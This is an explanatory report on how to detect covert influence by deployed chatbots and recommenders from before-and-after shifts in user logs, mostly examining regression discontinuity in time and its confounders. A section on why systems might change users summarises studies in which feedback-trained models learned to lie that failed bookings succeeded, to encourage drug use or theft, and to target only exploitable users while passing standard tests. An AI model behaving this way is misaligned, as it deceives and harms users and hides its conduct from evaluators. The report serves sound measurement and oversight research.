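# Detecting covert behavioural influence by deployed AI from before-and-after shifts in user logs

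## What would it mean to detect an AI's influence in user logs?

Companies that run chatbots and recommender systems often update them by swapping in a new model, rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user types anything) or changing the rule that ranks posts. Each update has a date, and the companies also keep user logs, which are time-stamped records of what people do on the service. An apparently simple way to detect an update's influence is to compare behaviour before and after that date and attribute the difference to the update. This method appeals to people worried about covert influence, meaning influence on beliefs, preferences or actions that the affected person is not aware of, because people cannot report influence they have not noticed, but it may still change their behaviour.

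A before-and-after comparison of user logs can show that behaviour changed without isolating the cause. *Sports Agent* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an Alibaba chatbot that answers questions about games and players. It launched in mainland China in June 2026, and its makers overhauled it that summer. The paper compares thirty days in July, under the old system, with thirty days in October, under the new one. The share of users who came back exactly seven days after their first recorded visit was 2.39 times as high in October, and the number of questions per user was 1.36 times as high. Chen and colleagues don't attribute these increases to the upgrade alone, because the two periods fell in different phases of the sporting year. Their traffic figures suggest that this could matter a lot, since questions about trades and signings made up 3.4% of queries during the playoffs, 32.1%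 in the offseason and 3.7% once the regular season began. The product's age may matter too, because by October its users could include people who had liked it enough to stay since June, and such people tend to return whatever version they get.

Calling a shift like this manipulation requires evidence that behaviour changed, that the update caused the change, and that the influence was manipulative. Most of the problems in this subject come from treating evidence for the first claim as evidence for the other two.

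### What a log records, and what it leaves out

WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, gives a fair idea of what user logs contain. Its users agreed to share their chats in return for free access. According to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), each record holds the full text of both sides, the model, the time, the number of turns, the language, moderation and toxicity labels, the country and state, and a hashed IP address (a scrambled version of the user's network address). People share network addresses and change them, so following one person from before a model update to after it involves some guesswork. A company with user accounts can follow individuals more reliably.

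Companies also log users' reactions. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) list the signals Meta tried for its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger: whether the user wrote again within ten minutes, gave a "love" or a thumbs up or down, or typed a comment. They found these signals noisy even after extensive filtering, and used only two, writing again and thumbs up, to select training data.

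Many analysts now add automated labels to the raw logs by having a language model read each conversation and assign it a category. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, labels each user message using the previous five turns as context, then gives the conversation its most common label. It checks every classifier against human judgement. The labels most relevant to this report come from *Who's in Charge?*, in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week of December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or with actions at odds with their values. On a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, more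 than 95% of the automated labels fell within one step of a human's. This standard is looser than it sounds because a one-step error can turn a mild case into a moderate one, and Sharma and colleagues count only cases rated moderate or severe.

The word "potential" is an important qualification, because a transcript seldom shows what a person values or what they did next, and it shows even less about their motives and friendships. Someone may send a message the chatbot drafted, regret it, and never mention it again, and they would look satisfied in the log. Sharma and colleagues could also look only at single conversations, so they would have missed a belief that hardened over several months of chats.

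Changes in user logs can look like improvements in welfare when they aren't. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) worked on Ash, a mental health chatbot. In simulated conversations, they selected the replies most likely to get the user's agreement. Labels for distress fell by 2.9 percentage points, but the simulated users also wrote shorter messages, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that they were disclosing less, with no gain in welfare. An analyst who tracked only the distress label would have reported an improvement. A depression questionnaire would be a better measure, but it burdens users and many drop out, so at this scale analysts have to rely on logs.

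### Why a system might change its users

An AI can influence its users without anyone intending it to. A company that trains a system on engagement or approval rewards whatever raises them, including changes in the user. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gave an early statement of the problem. Its example is a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks, which can raise its score equally well by making better predictions or by acquiring an audience that is easier to predict. The paper calls the second route auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. The audience can change because some readers leave and others stay (covariate shift), or because a given reader comes to want different things (concept shift).

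An incentive may exist without the system ever acting on it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when the training procedure cannot detect it, for instance because the procedure counts only the immediate click, and revealed when the procedure can. To show the difference, they built a toy news service in which, by design, showing readers a topic raised their interest in it, and readers who liked the top story became more likely to return. They trained some recommenders for accuracy in the ordinary way and others for the same goal by population-based training, which runs twenty recommenders side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The population-trained recommenders became accurate sooner and also shifted readers' interests faster and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, the extra drift appeared only in those that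 were right more than 60% of the time.

The experiment included the drift by design, so it cannot tell us whether the same happens with real news feeds. It does show that a change in training method can reveal a previously hidden incentive, even when the stated objective stays the same. This is awkward for anyone reading logs, because such a change would look like routine engineering in a company's records.

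Later work has made the mechanism more concrete. Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), reports a simulation by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which a simple recommender learned to tamper with the preferences of simulated users who became more polarised when they saw opposing views. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that training a chatbot on human ratings can reward it for controlling the person who gives them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this by training a small Llama model on thumbs up and down from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. In therapy-like chats, it learned to encourage drug use or theft if the user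 would reward encouragement. When only 2% of users were open to this, it learned to recognise them from cues in their background and behaved properly with the rest. The manipulative models often did no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxicity than they had before training.

All of that happened in simulation. Deployed products create the same pressure, but its effect is less certain. Nie and colleagues write that Meta's social chatbots "are optimized directly for product engagement metrics". *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a Pinterest recommender that gives extra weight to training examples in which a user takes up a new use of the service. This rewards the recommender for changing people's habits, though perhaps harmlessly. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, picking replies for agreement alone achieved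 95% of the predicted gain in returning users from a balanced mixture of 26 signals. They concluded that picking for agreement alone amounted to sycophancy, and gave real users a model trained on the mixture instead.

Evidence from real users is mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential drew a higher share of thumbs up than average, so training on raw ratings would push a model toward disempowering replies. Ratings were well below average, however, where users had visibly acted against their own values, often with some expression of regret. When the researchers used one of Anthropic's own preference models (a model trained to score replies as human raters would) to choose among candidate replies, the rate of disempowering replies hardly changed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that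 after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long. A system rewarded for longer conversations might learn to express or encourage romantic interest. But people already inclined to talk for hours may be more likely to send and receive such messages, and the correlation cannot distinguish this from an effect of the messages themselves.

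### The effect, and what comes mixed in with it

To say that an update influenced people is to compare what they did with what they would otherwise have done. Statisticians write this with potential outcomes. Suppose the measure is the share of a user's chats that a classifier flags as worrying. For each user active after the update, let Y(1) be that share in the following weeks with the update in place, and Y(0) the share the same user would have had in the same weeks without it. The effect on that user is Y(1) − Y(0), and the target effect is the average over all the users active after the update:

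T = average of [Y(1) − Y(0)]

The log supplies Y(1), apart from labelling errors. Y(0) is the counterfactual, and a log in which every user received the update doesn't contain it, however large the log is. The definition also requires the analyst to choose a period, because the effect in the first week and the effect in the third month are different quantities. Li (2026) notes in *When Both Sides Adapt* that people stop asking for a task once they have learned that the old model fails at it, so a better model may appear to change nothing until they try again.

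In place of the counterfactual, the naive method uses the past. Let D be the measured average after the update minus the measured average before it. Then

D = T + S + E + C + M

where S stands for trend and season, E for simultaneous events, C for changes in who uses the service, and M for changes in measurement. To see why, walk backwards from "after" to "before". Start with the later users and take away the update, which removes T. Keep the same people and move them back to the earlier weeks, which removes whatever the calendar did to them (S) and whatever else happened around the launch (E). Exchange them for the people who were actually there in the earlier weeks (C). Finally, exchange the measuring instrument for the one in use at the time (M). The steps add up exactly, so D equals the target effect only when the other four terms are zero or happen to cancel.

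S, C and E are seldom zero. The sports chatbot is an especially obvious case of S, but slower changes matter too. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) treats it as normal for prompts to drift over time and between groups of users after a model's release, and newcomers add to the drift through C. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026) describes how a large company's launch of a new model coincides with marketing campaigns, press coverage and customers hearing the news. These effects, which belong to E, are harder to deal with than S because an analyst can estimate the usual December pattern from earlier Decembers, but has no earlier year from which to estimate the effect of a launch's advertising. If people confide in the new version of a chatbot because it was advertised as a good listener, the analyst also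 has to decide whether the advertisement counts as part of the update, which is a question of definition that data cannot settle.

M is easy to forget because it has nothing to do with users. Zhu and colleagues divided conversations among four language models, which judged whether the user was agreeing with the chatbot. Before any intervention, the judges' rates of agreement ranged from 8.5% to 22.2%. If a company had used the strictest judge before an update and the most lenient one after it, agreement would have appeared to more than double. A subtler version of this problem occurs when the classifier stays the same but the new model writes in a different style, since the classifier may then label the same substance differently.

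### A rise with nothing behind it

Suppose a classifier flags 8% of a chatbot's personal-advice chats and 1% of its other chats, both before and after an update. (These rates are close to the two extremes that Sharma and colleagues found, about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and under 1% for software development. The traffic shares below are invented.) If personal advice grows from 10% of chats before the update to 15% after it, the overall flagged rate rises from 1.7% to 2.05%.

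| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Personal-advice chats, share of traffic | 10% | 15% |
| Flagged rate in personal-advice chats | 8% | 8% |
| Flagged rate in other chats | 1% | 1% |
| Overall flagged rate | 0.10 × 8% + 0.90 × 1% = 1.70% | 0.15 × 8% + 0.85 × 1% = 2.05% |

The overall rate has risen by 0.35 percentage points, or about a fifth. With a million chats in each period, that means 20,500 flagged chats, up from 17,000, a difference of about eighteen standard errors if each chat counts as independent. Any significance test would rule out chance, but chance was never the likely explanation. A larger log would rule it out more firmly without showing what caused the rise.

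The update may still have had an effect, because the table would be identical under any of three explanations for the rise in personal-advice chats. If a newspaper article brought in lonely new users, the rise belongs to C or E. If it was January and people were reassessing their marriages, it belongs to S. But if the new model was so much warmer that existing users began to bring it their private troubles, the update caused the rise, and the whole 0.35 points belongs to T.

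Li gives the algebra for this last possibility. The difference between two models in live use splits into a performance effect, which is the change on the prompts people were already sending, and a composition effect, which comes from the change in what they send. In the example, the performance effect is zero, so the composition effect accounts for the whole difference.

The two parts can also move in opposite directions. Li imagines two models drafting emails. Both succeed on 90% of routine requests, but the new one succeeds on 70% of difficult requests and the old one on only 30%. The new model's routine drafts are also more impressive, which encourages its users to try harder requests. In the second round, 80 of the 90 users who continue bring a difficult request, compared with 10 of 90 for the old model. Averaged over the two rounds, the new model succeeds 81.1% of the time, less than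 the old model's 86.7%, despite being the better model. A model could also raise its success rate by nudging people towards easy requests, for instance through the follow-up tasks it suggests, so looking only at the total can mislead an analyst in either direction.

### Three questions, and the evidence each one needs

Finding out whether behaviour changed requires measuring it in the same way before and after the date, and calculating rates within each kind of chat as well as overall. Sharma and colleagues ran the same classifiers on each month of a sample of more than half a million conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. (They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. A company that deletes its chats may have no earlier data for comparison.) Disempowerment potential increased over the period, with a sharp rise around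 June 2025. High-risk topics had become more common, as in the worked example, but the flagged rate had also risen within those topics, so something besides the mix of topics had changed among users who leave ratings.

We can't tell from the same data whether an update caused the change, because that depends on what would have happened without it. The rise came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it built up over several months, and a new model acting alone should have produced a more sudden increase. Sharma and colleagues offer other explanations that also fit. Users may have grown more willing to disclose their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. Complaints about simple failures may also have declined as models improved, leaving the troubling chats as a larger share of what remained. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute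 the rise to any single cause, which seems right. To go further, they would have needed a comparison that approximated the same users without the new models.

Even if someone finds a shift and shows that the update caused it, the third question is still open, because most useful products change behaviour. Krueger and colleagues mention a system that warns drivers of collisions. If it works, drivers brake and the predicted crashes never happen, which is an unobjectionable case of auto-induced distributional shift. Definitions of manipulation differ, but they require something besides an effect, such as concealment, an incentive to influence, or harm. Evidence of these comes mostly from what the system wrote and what its training rewarded, rather than from counts of user behaviour. For example, OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 ChatGPT update within days for being too flattering, and the flattery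 was visible in the text of its replies.

A small shift in the average can also reflect a serious change for a few users. Williams and colleagues trained a model that misbehaved only with the 2% of users who would reward it. Suppose those users account for 2% of chats. If their flagged rate rose by 17.5 percentage points and everyone else's stayed the same, the overall rate would rise by 0.35 points. It rose by the same amount in the worked example, where no kind of chat had become worse. Telling the two cases apart would require breaking the rate down by user or reading the conversations.

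## When does a jump at the update date identify the update's effect?

Seasons and long-run trends usually change behaviour gradually, whereas an update arrives on a particular day. Regression discontinuity in time (RDiT) exploits this contrast. The analyst fits one trend line to the days before the update and another to the days after it, and reads the gap between the two lines at the update date as the effect. If y_t is the flagged share of chats on day t, c is the date of the update, and A_t is 0 before that date and 1 from then on, the usual regression is

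y_t = a + b(t − c) + J·A_t + k(t − c)·A_t + controls + e_t

The trend before the update has slope b and reaches the level a at the update date. J is the jump at that date, k is the change in slope afterwards, and e_t is whatever remains unexplained. The controls usually cover factors such as the day of the week.

An interrupted time series analysis can use the same equation. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, illustrate the method with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began in January 2005. They fitted a trend to monthly hospital admissions for acute coronary events and found that admissions after the ban were 11% lower than expected from the earlier trend.

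The two methods differ in what the analyst takes from the fit. In an interrupted time series, the old trend line, extended past the date, serves as the counterfactual, so the effect s days after the update is J + k·s. In RDiT, the analyst keeps only J, and the slopes are there to put the two lines in the right place at the date. An interrupted time series can therefore answer questions about later months, but only by assuming that the old trend would have continued through them. In practice the boundary is blurred, and many people who use the name RDiT interpret the slopes too. (A relative, the regression kink design, looks only for a change in slope, and one study has applied it to WildChat.)

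The (t − c) in the last term is easy to get wrong. The tutorial originally multiplied A_t by t alone, and Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) replaced that formula in a corrigendum because it could mislead people about what the coefficients mean. Suppose an update on day 100 raises the level by 2 points and the slope by 0.1 points a day. With t alone, the coefficient on A_t measures the gap between the two lines on day 0, which is 2 − 0.1 × 100 = −8. An analyst who took this for the jump would report an 8-point fall when the level had risen by 2 points.

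### What has to be smooth

J equals the update's effect only if behaviour would have changed smoothly across that date without the update. The flagged share of chats can climb all through November, for example, as long as only the update makes it jump on the day.

This assumption removes only some of the terms that contaminate a before-and-after difference. Trend and season (S) drop out of J because they hardly change from one day to the next, and so does any slow turnover of users (C). Simultaneous events (E), changes in measurement (M) and a sudden influx of new users remain if they fall on the update date. Leventer and Nevo (2024), in *Correcting invalid regression discontinuity designs with multiple time period data*, prove more generally that the observed jump is the effect on those treated plus the jump that would have happened anyway. A log from around the update date contains only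 the sum of these two jumps.

A change in measurement can produce a convincing jump. Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth*, tracked the visits that ChatGPT sent to their company's website. The share of those visits counted as "engaged" rose from 49% in January 2026 to 90% in May, and most of the rise came in mid-March, when the rules for filtering out bots changed. If OpenAI had updated ChatGPT that week, an analyst using RDiT would have attributed the jump in engagement to the new model.

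Daily records can jump even in an ordinary week. If an update goes out on a Monday, the day before is a Sunday, and people use chatbots differently at weekends. The analyst therefore has to estimate how Mondays usually differ from Sundays, which takes many weeks of data, most of them far from the update.

### More data, further from the date

Some of RDiT's reputation comes from ordinary regression discontinuity, which can come close to an experiment. Hausman and Rapson (2017), in *Regression Discontinuity in Time*, compare the two using a hypothetical rule that requires power stations to fit a pollution filter. If the rule covers only stations above 1,000 megawatts, a researcher can compare stations of 990 and 1,010 megawatts, which probably differ in little else. Collecting more data brings in more stations close to the threshold. But if every station fits the filter on the same day, there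 is only one day just before the threshold and one just after, so collecting more data means adding days further away. Most of the fourteen published RDiT papers they examined used at least two years of data, and several used eight or more, which is long enough for other things to change.

A chatbot company may have millions of users on each side of the date, which makes each day's average very precise but doesn't add any days to the comparison. A news story or an outage on Wednesday affects everyone who logs in that day, so they share much of the same error.

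One design avoids this problem, though Hausman and Rapson deliberately exclude it from RDiT. In Koichiro Ito's study of an electricity rebate, customers qualified if they had opened their account before a certain date. That date was chosen long after it had passed, so nobody could have rushed to meet it, and customers on both sides of it could be compared over the same weeks. A chatbot company could do the same by giving a new model only to accounts opened before some past date, but not with an update that everyone receives.

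To find out how much the distance matters, Hausman and Rapson inserted an artificial drop of about 18% (0.2 in the logarithm) into real ozone readings from 108 American monitoring stations, at ten randomly chosen dates. They then tried to recover the drop in several ways. One fitted a flexible curve (a polynomial) to eight years of data, with a jump at the date. Another fitted a straight line to the thirty days on each side. The simplest compared monthly averages before and after, allowing for weather, season and a trend.

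| True effect | Eight-year polynomial | Thirty days each side | Monthly before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2, permanent | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| −0.2 for one year, then zero | −0.27 | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| −0.2 for one month, then zero | −0.05 | −0.20 | about 0 |
| Builds up to −0.2 over seven days, then permanent | −0.20 | −0.11 | −0.19 |

When the effect was immediate and permanent, every method's estimates were correct on average. The thirty-day estimates were much noisier, with a standard deviation of 0.29 across stations and dates, compared with 0.11 for the polynomial. With that spread around −0.19, roughly a quarter of the thirty-day estimates would have the wrong sign. Researchers are tempted to use more data because of this noise.

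The second row shows the danger in doing so. The polynomial gave −0.27 for an effect that began at −0.2 and faded to nothing after a year. That estimate is further from zero than the effect ever was, whereas one would expect a method that uses all eight years to give some average of −0.2 and zero. This is probably because the curve bends to follow the later recovery, which widens the gap at the date. Hausman and Rapson point out that an unrelated shock in the opposite direction would have the same result. A competitor's launch next spring could therefore change the estimated effect of an update made this autumn.

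The effects of most chatbot updates probably change over time, since curiosity about a new model fades and people are slow to retry tasks that the old one failed at. A gradual release is also a problem. Judging by the last row, if a company extends an update to more users each day for a week, an estimate from a thirty-day window will be only about half the eventual effect.

Habits complicate this further, because what people do today partly depends on what they did yesterday. Suppose an update changes behaviour by β on its first day, and a fraction α of each day's change carries over to the next. The effect is β + αβ on the second day and approaches β/(1 − α) in the long run. With β = −0.2 and α = 0.7, the long-run effect is −0.67, more than three times the first-day effect. In Hausman and Rapson's simulations of this case, the polynomial gave −0.68 and the thirty-day line gave −0.52, so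 neither measured the first-day effect that a jump at the date seems to represent. Including the previous day's value in the regression separates the first-day effect from the long-run one, but only if the behaviour itself persists. Including it is a mistake if the persistence comes from outside influences that last several days, such as a heatwave.

### Waiting for the new version

In ordinary regression discontinuity, researchers check whether unusually many units fall just on one side of the threshold. An unusual number of power stations at 990 megawatts would suggest that their owners had avoided the rule. This check doesn't work when the threshold is a date, because dates are always evenly spaced. A sudden rise in the number of users in a chatbot's log wouldn't show whether people had timed their use around the update. New users may have been waiting for it, but they may also have come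 because it was good or because they saw an advertisement.

People who know an update is coming can also change their behaviour beforehand. Users might save difficult tasks for the new model, making the old model's last weeks unusually quiet and the new model's first weeks unusually busy. Hausman and Rapson conclude that RDiT estimates the treatment's effect combined with any anticipation or avoidance, and that no test can separate them.

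For these reasons they regard RDiT with a single series as closer to an event study than to an experiment. In an event study, the researcher models the period before an event, uses the model to forecast the period after it, and attributes the forecast error to the event. Financial economists have done this for decades, so on this view RDiT is an old method under a new name. That seems right for any update that everyone gets on the same day. The old name also makes it clearer that the result depends on the forecast. Event studies of share prices can be persuasive because prices react within minutes, and little else happens in that time. A change in what people confide to a chatbot could take months, and the forecast has to stay accurate throughout.

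### Sixty days with the information of eleven

Even if nothing else happened on the update date, the analyst would still have to decide whether a jump is larger than chance would produce. Ordinary regression assumes that each day's error is independent of the last, but busy or gloomy days tend to cluster, a pattern called serial correlation or autocorrelation.

If the correlation between one day's error and the next is ρ, and it dies away steadily after that, n days give about as much information about an average as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent days. With sixty days and ρ = 0.7, that comes to 60 × 0.3/1.7, or about eleven. The true standard error is then about 2.4 times the one that ordinary regression reports, and a test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time would raise one about 40% of the time. The exact penalty is different for a jump between two sloping lines, but there is still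 a penalty. In Hausman and Rapson's artificial data, the standard deviation of the thirty-day estimate was 0.51 when the errors were independent and 1.34 when ρ was 0.7. (Part of this increase arises because the series itself becomes more variable when shocks linger.)

More days of data don't necessarily solve the problem. Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, simulated series of between 6 and 100 points. When the errors were correlated, ordinary regression's confidence intervals became less reliable as the series grew longer. The Durbin-Watson test, the standard check for autocorrelation, detected it only 7% of the time and wrongly indicated none 63% of the time in series with 48 points and a correlation of 0.2, which is typical of the published studies they had reviewed.

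The Newey-West and Prais-Winsten methods handle correlation between successive points better than ordinary regression, but they can give different results. Newey-West keeps the ordinary estimate and widens its standard error, while Prais-Winsten first transforms the data to remove the correlation. Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues (2023), in *In praise of Prais‐Winsten*, tested both on simulated series. In series of fifty points or fewer, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 74.3% of the time with Newey-West and 88.0% of the time with Prais-Winsten. They also applied the methods to thirteen years of child pneumonia admissions in Kenya, before and after the introduction of a vaccine. The estimated reduction was about 27% with every method, but it was statistically significant with ordinary regression (confidence interval from an 11.5% to a 39.8% reduction) and not with Prais-Winsten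 (from a 2.2% increase to a 47.0% reduction).

### What else happens on launch day

Better standard errors don't correct for events that share the update's date. Lopez Bernal and colleagues treat simultaneous events as a special category of confounder. For an AI update, these include the launch's marketing and press coverage, as well as a new app design or price change released on the same day. They coincide because the same people planned them together. More important updates are likely to have more of them, so RDiT is weakest for the big releases that people most want to study.

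The usual advice, to measure a confounder and add it to the regression, works if the confounder also varies at times other than the update date. But if advertising goes from nothing to a million dollars a day on that date and stays there, its column in the data is a multiple of the update indicator A_t, and the regression can't separate their effects. The analyst would need the advertising to start a week later, for example, or to run in only some countries.

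RDiT is better suited to unannounced updates. If a company rewords a chatbot's system prompt without telling anyone, users can't anticipate the change and newspapers won't report it. Such updates are also good candidates for covert influence, because users have no particular reason to look for a difference. The analyst still has to check the company's records for anything else released the same day, including changes to the logging.

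An update that is later withdrawn offers more evidence. If behaviour jumps when the update arrives and jumps back when it is withdrawn, a confounder could explain both jumps only by appearing and disappearing on the same two days. Lopez Bernal and colleagues list withdrawing the intervention among the ways to strengthen an interrupted time series. The evidence is weaker if the withdrawal is widely reported, as it was for the flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025, because reading about the flattery may also change how users behave.

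### Repairs, and what they leave broken

Researchers often leave out the days just before and after the update, which is called a donut design. This removes activity from people who were only trying out the new version, and tasks that users had saved up for it. It doesn't remove lasting changes, such as new users who came because of the advertising and stayed. Researchers must also extend the two trend lines across a wider gap, so the estimate depends more on the lines' shape.

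Hausman and Rapson propose a method called augmented local linear estimation. The analyst first uses several years of data to estimate the effects of weekdays, seasons and similar influences, and subtracts them. The analyst then fits a straight line on each side of the date, using only the nearest thirty days or so, and measures the gap between the lines at that date. This avoids the problems with the polynomial and still uses enough Mondays to estimate a Monday effect. Precision improved only modestly in the ozone data, where the standard deviation fell from 0.29 to 0.26. That is still larger than the effect itself, so only a big change would stand out. The method also needs a long history, which a new chatbot doesn't have.

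Leventer and Nevo estimate the jump that would have happened anyway and subtract it. One of their examples is a Norwegian school reform that applied to children born on or after 1 January 1978. Children born in January differ from those born in December in any year, partly because they are the oldest in their class, so researchers subtracted the gap found in years without a reform. An analyst could do the same for an update released on 1 September, since students return at about that time every year.

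The estimate of the update's effect depends on how the jump on that date would have changed from year to year without the update. In an invented example, the flagged share of chats jumps by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 percentage points on the same September date in three successive years, then by 0.5 points on that date in the fourth year, when the update is released. If the ordinary September jump is constant, the best estimate of it is the average of the first three, 0.3 points, so the estimated effect of the update is 0.2 points. If the ordinary jump grows by 0.1 points each year, it would have reached 0.5 without the update, so the effect is zero. Three earlier years are too few to show reliably which assumption is right. Leventer and Nevo had this problem in their study of Italian towns' debts, where the data didn't support a constant jump and they assumed a straight-line trend instead.

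Their method has other limits when the threshold is a date. They designed it for many units on each side of a threshold, such as towns just above and below 5,000 inhabitants, whereas a chatbot's log contains only one noisy jump a year. The method also requires that earlier years had no updates near the same date, which is a hard condition to meet for a product that changes every few weeks. And it corrects only for jumps that recur each year, so the effect of a one-off advertising campaign stays in the estimate.

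### Dates on which nothing happened

As a simple check, the analyst can run a placebo test by repeating the analysis on dates with no update and counting how often it finds a jump as large as the one at the update date.

The study of ChatGPT referrals shows how much difference this can make. It examined a change to a website rather than a new model, but the statistical problem is the same. In January 2026 Watanabe and Nakayashiki's company, Glasp, rewrote a large set of pages on its site so that ChatGPT would send more people to them. Between January and May, visits from ChatGPT grew 6.1 times for the rewritten pages and 3.5 times for the site's other pages, because ChatGPT was sending more people everywhere. To remove this general growth, Watanabe and Nakayashiki analysed the ratio of visits between the two groups of pages over 47 weeks. The ratio had already been rising by 2.7% a week,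 and in January it jumped to 1.82 times the level that the trend implied.

The regression gave this jump a p-value of 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a jump at least this large about once in a thousand times. But when Watanabe and Nakayashiki compared it with placebo jumps, measured at imaginary events before the rewriting, the p-value was 0.16. The largest placebo jump was 0.65 on the logarithmic scale, which exceeds the real jump of 0.60. They reasonably call the effect suggestive.

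Bottomley and colleagues' simulations help explain the disagreement. The regression used Newey-West standard errors on fewer than fifty points, and in the simulations that method's intervals were much too narrow under those conditions. The placebo result of 0.16 may be somewhat too pessimistic, because an imaginary event in the middle of the early period has fewer weeks before it than the real one, so placebo jumps will tend to scatter more widely. In several other checks, such as leaving out a spike in May, the estimates stayed between about 1.8 and 2.3. But all of those checks used the same January, so anything else that favoured the rewritten pages that month would have affected every estimate.

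Testing placebo dates can also show that a method finds effects almost everywhere. Brogly and McElroy (2025), in *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?*, measured 175 features of language, such as the frequency of pronouns, in 451 million headlines and links from 2016 to 2023. For each feature, they tested whether the trend changed after the release of ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot. They then ran the same test on the dates of the earlier models GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and Gopher. Journalists are unlikely to have used the first three much, and as far as Brogly and McElroy know, DeepMind never opened Gopher to the public. Yet 91 of the features that appeared to change after ChatGPT or Copilot had also changed after at least one of these earlier dates.

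Brogly and McElroy sensibly discarded those features and kept 13 that had passed their comparison with the earlier models. Even these 13 may be noise, because testing 175 features at two dates, with a 5% risk of error in each test, should flag between 9 and 17 of them by chance, depending on how closely the results for the two dates agree. That calculation assumes accurate standard errors, but Brogly and McElroy didn't correct for autocorrelation because they had so many regressions to run. They also looked for changes in slope across nearly seven years. If a feature's true path is a gentle curve, two straight lines will fit it better than one wherever the analyst puts the break, so almost any date can look like a turning point.

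When the update is a product launch, placebo dates can't separate its effect from the effect of the publicity around it. They show how large a jump noise can produce on ordinary days, but those days have no press coverage or advertising. A jump larger than those at all the placebo dates is therefore probably real, but the publicity may have caused it. A better comparison would be a day when the company ran a big campaign without changing the model, if there is one.

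### Thousands of reasonable analyses

Anyone who runs an RDiT has to choose how long a window to use, whether to group the data by day or by month, and how many days to drop around the date. In *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, Cassee and Feldt (2025) measured how much such choices matter by rerunning an earlier study in 3,072 ways, all of which they considered defensible. That study, which Cassee co-wrote, examined 685 software projects that adopted a tool that automatically tests each change to the code. It found that programmers then wrote fewer comments when reviewing each other's work, but made just as many changes.

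Only six of the 3,072 analyses matched the original on all four outcomes. In about a third, at least one of the original claims lost its statistical support. In another third, at least one result was what Cassee and Feldt call opposite, and in the rest at least one regression couldn't be fitted. The length of the periods into which they grouped the data mattered most. Changing it alone altered the overall verdict in 86.3% of cases, and even rounding the numbers differently did so in about 2%.

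These figures make the method look slightly worse than it is. An analysis counted as a match only if it agreed with the original on the direction and significance of three coefficients for each of four outcomes, a demanding standard. "Opposite" also included cases where the original had found no effect and the new analysis found one. Taken separately, each of the two results about comments was seldom reversed, but held up in only about a fifth of the analyses, which is still a poor record for a published finding.

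This freedom is a problem because a company with enough reasonable analyses to choose from could probably report either an alarming jump in its logs or none, whichever it hoped to find. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance, based on what they know about the intervention, whether they expect a change in level, slope or both, because choosing the model that best fits the results makes chance findings more likely. A company is well placed to follow this advice, since it knows the date of an update before anyone else does and can write down the whole analysis before the release. This would stop it from picking the answer it likes, although the analysis it wrote down could still give a misleading result by chance. It would do better to publish the results of the reasonable alternatives as well.

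## What have studies of behaviour around update dates found?

Few researchers have published studies of behaviour around AI update dates, and most of them were outsiders using public data rather than a company's full logs. All of them found some change. How much they can conclude about the cause depends on the shape of the change, because a rise over several months raises different doubts from a sudden change on a single day.

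### Rises that took months

Sharma and colleagues had access to Anthropic's own records. They tracked disempowerment potential, signs of actual disempowerment, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written, and "amplifying factors" that may make someone easier to influence, such as emotional attachment to Claude, dependence on it or a personal crisis. All three increased between late 2024 and late 2025, though each stayed below 10% of rated conversations. Signs of actual disempowerment rose in the summer of 2025, after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but fell again at the end of the period.

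Disempowerment potential rose even within the six highest-risk topics, so a change in the mix of topics can't be the whole explanation. But the mix of questions within a topic may also have changed. In relationships, for example, users might move from asking how to word a birthday message to asking whether to leave their husband, which would raise the flagged rate for that topic. Sharma and colleagues used finer categories here than in the rest of their study, which makes such a shift within a category less likely but doesn't rule it out.

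The check also doesn't account for changes in who leaves ratings. Suppose users rate 1,000 relationship chats in a month. In 500 of them, users are complaining about simple failures, such as Claude losing track of the conversation. The classifier flags 30 of the other 500, so the flagged rate is 3%. A better model then halves the number of simple failures, so users rate only 750 chats. The classifier still flags 30, and the rate rises to 4%. The update caused this rise by removing complaints, not by making any conversation more disempowering. Even a randomised experiment would find that the new model raised the flagged share of rated chats, but it would be wrong to interpret this as growing influence.

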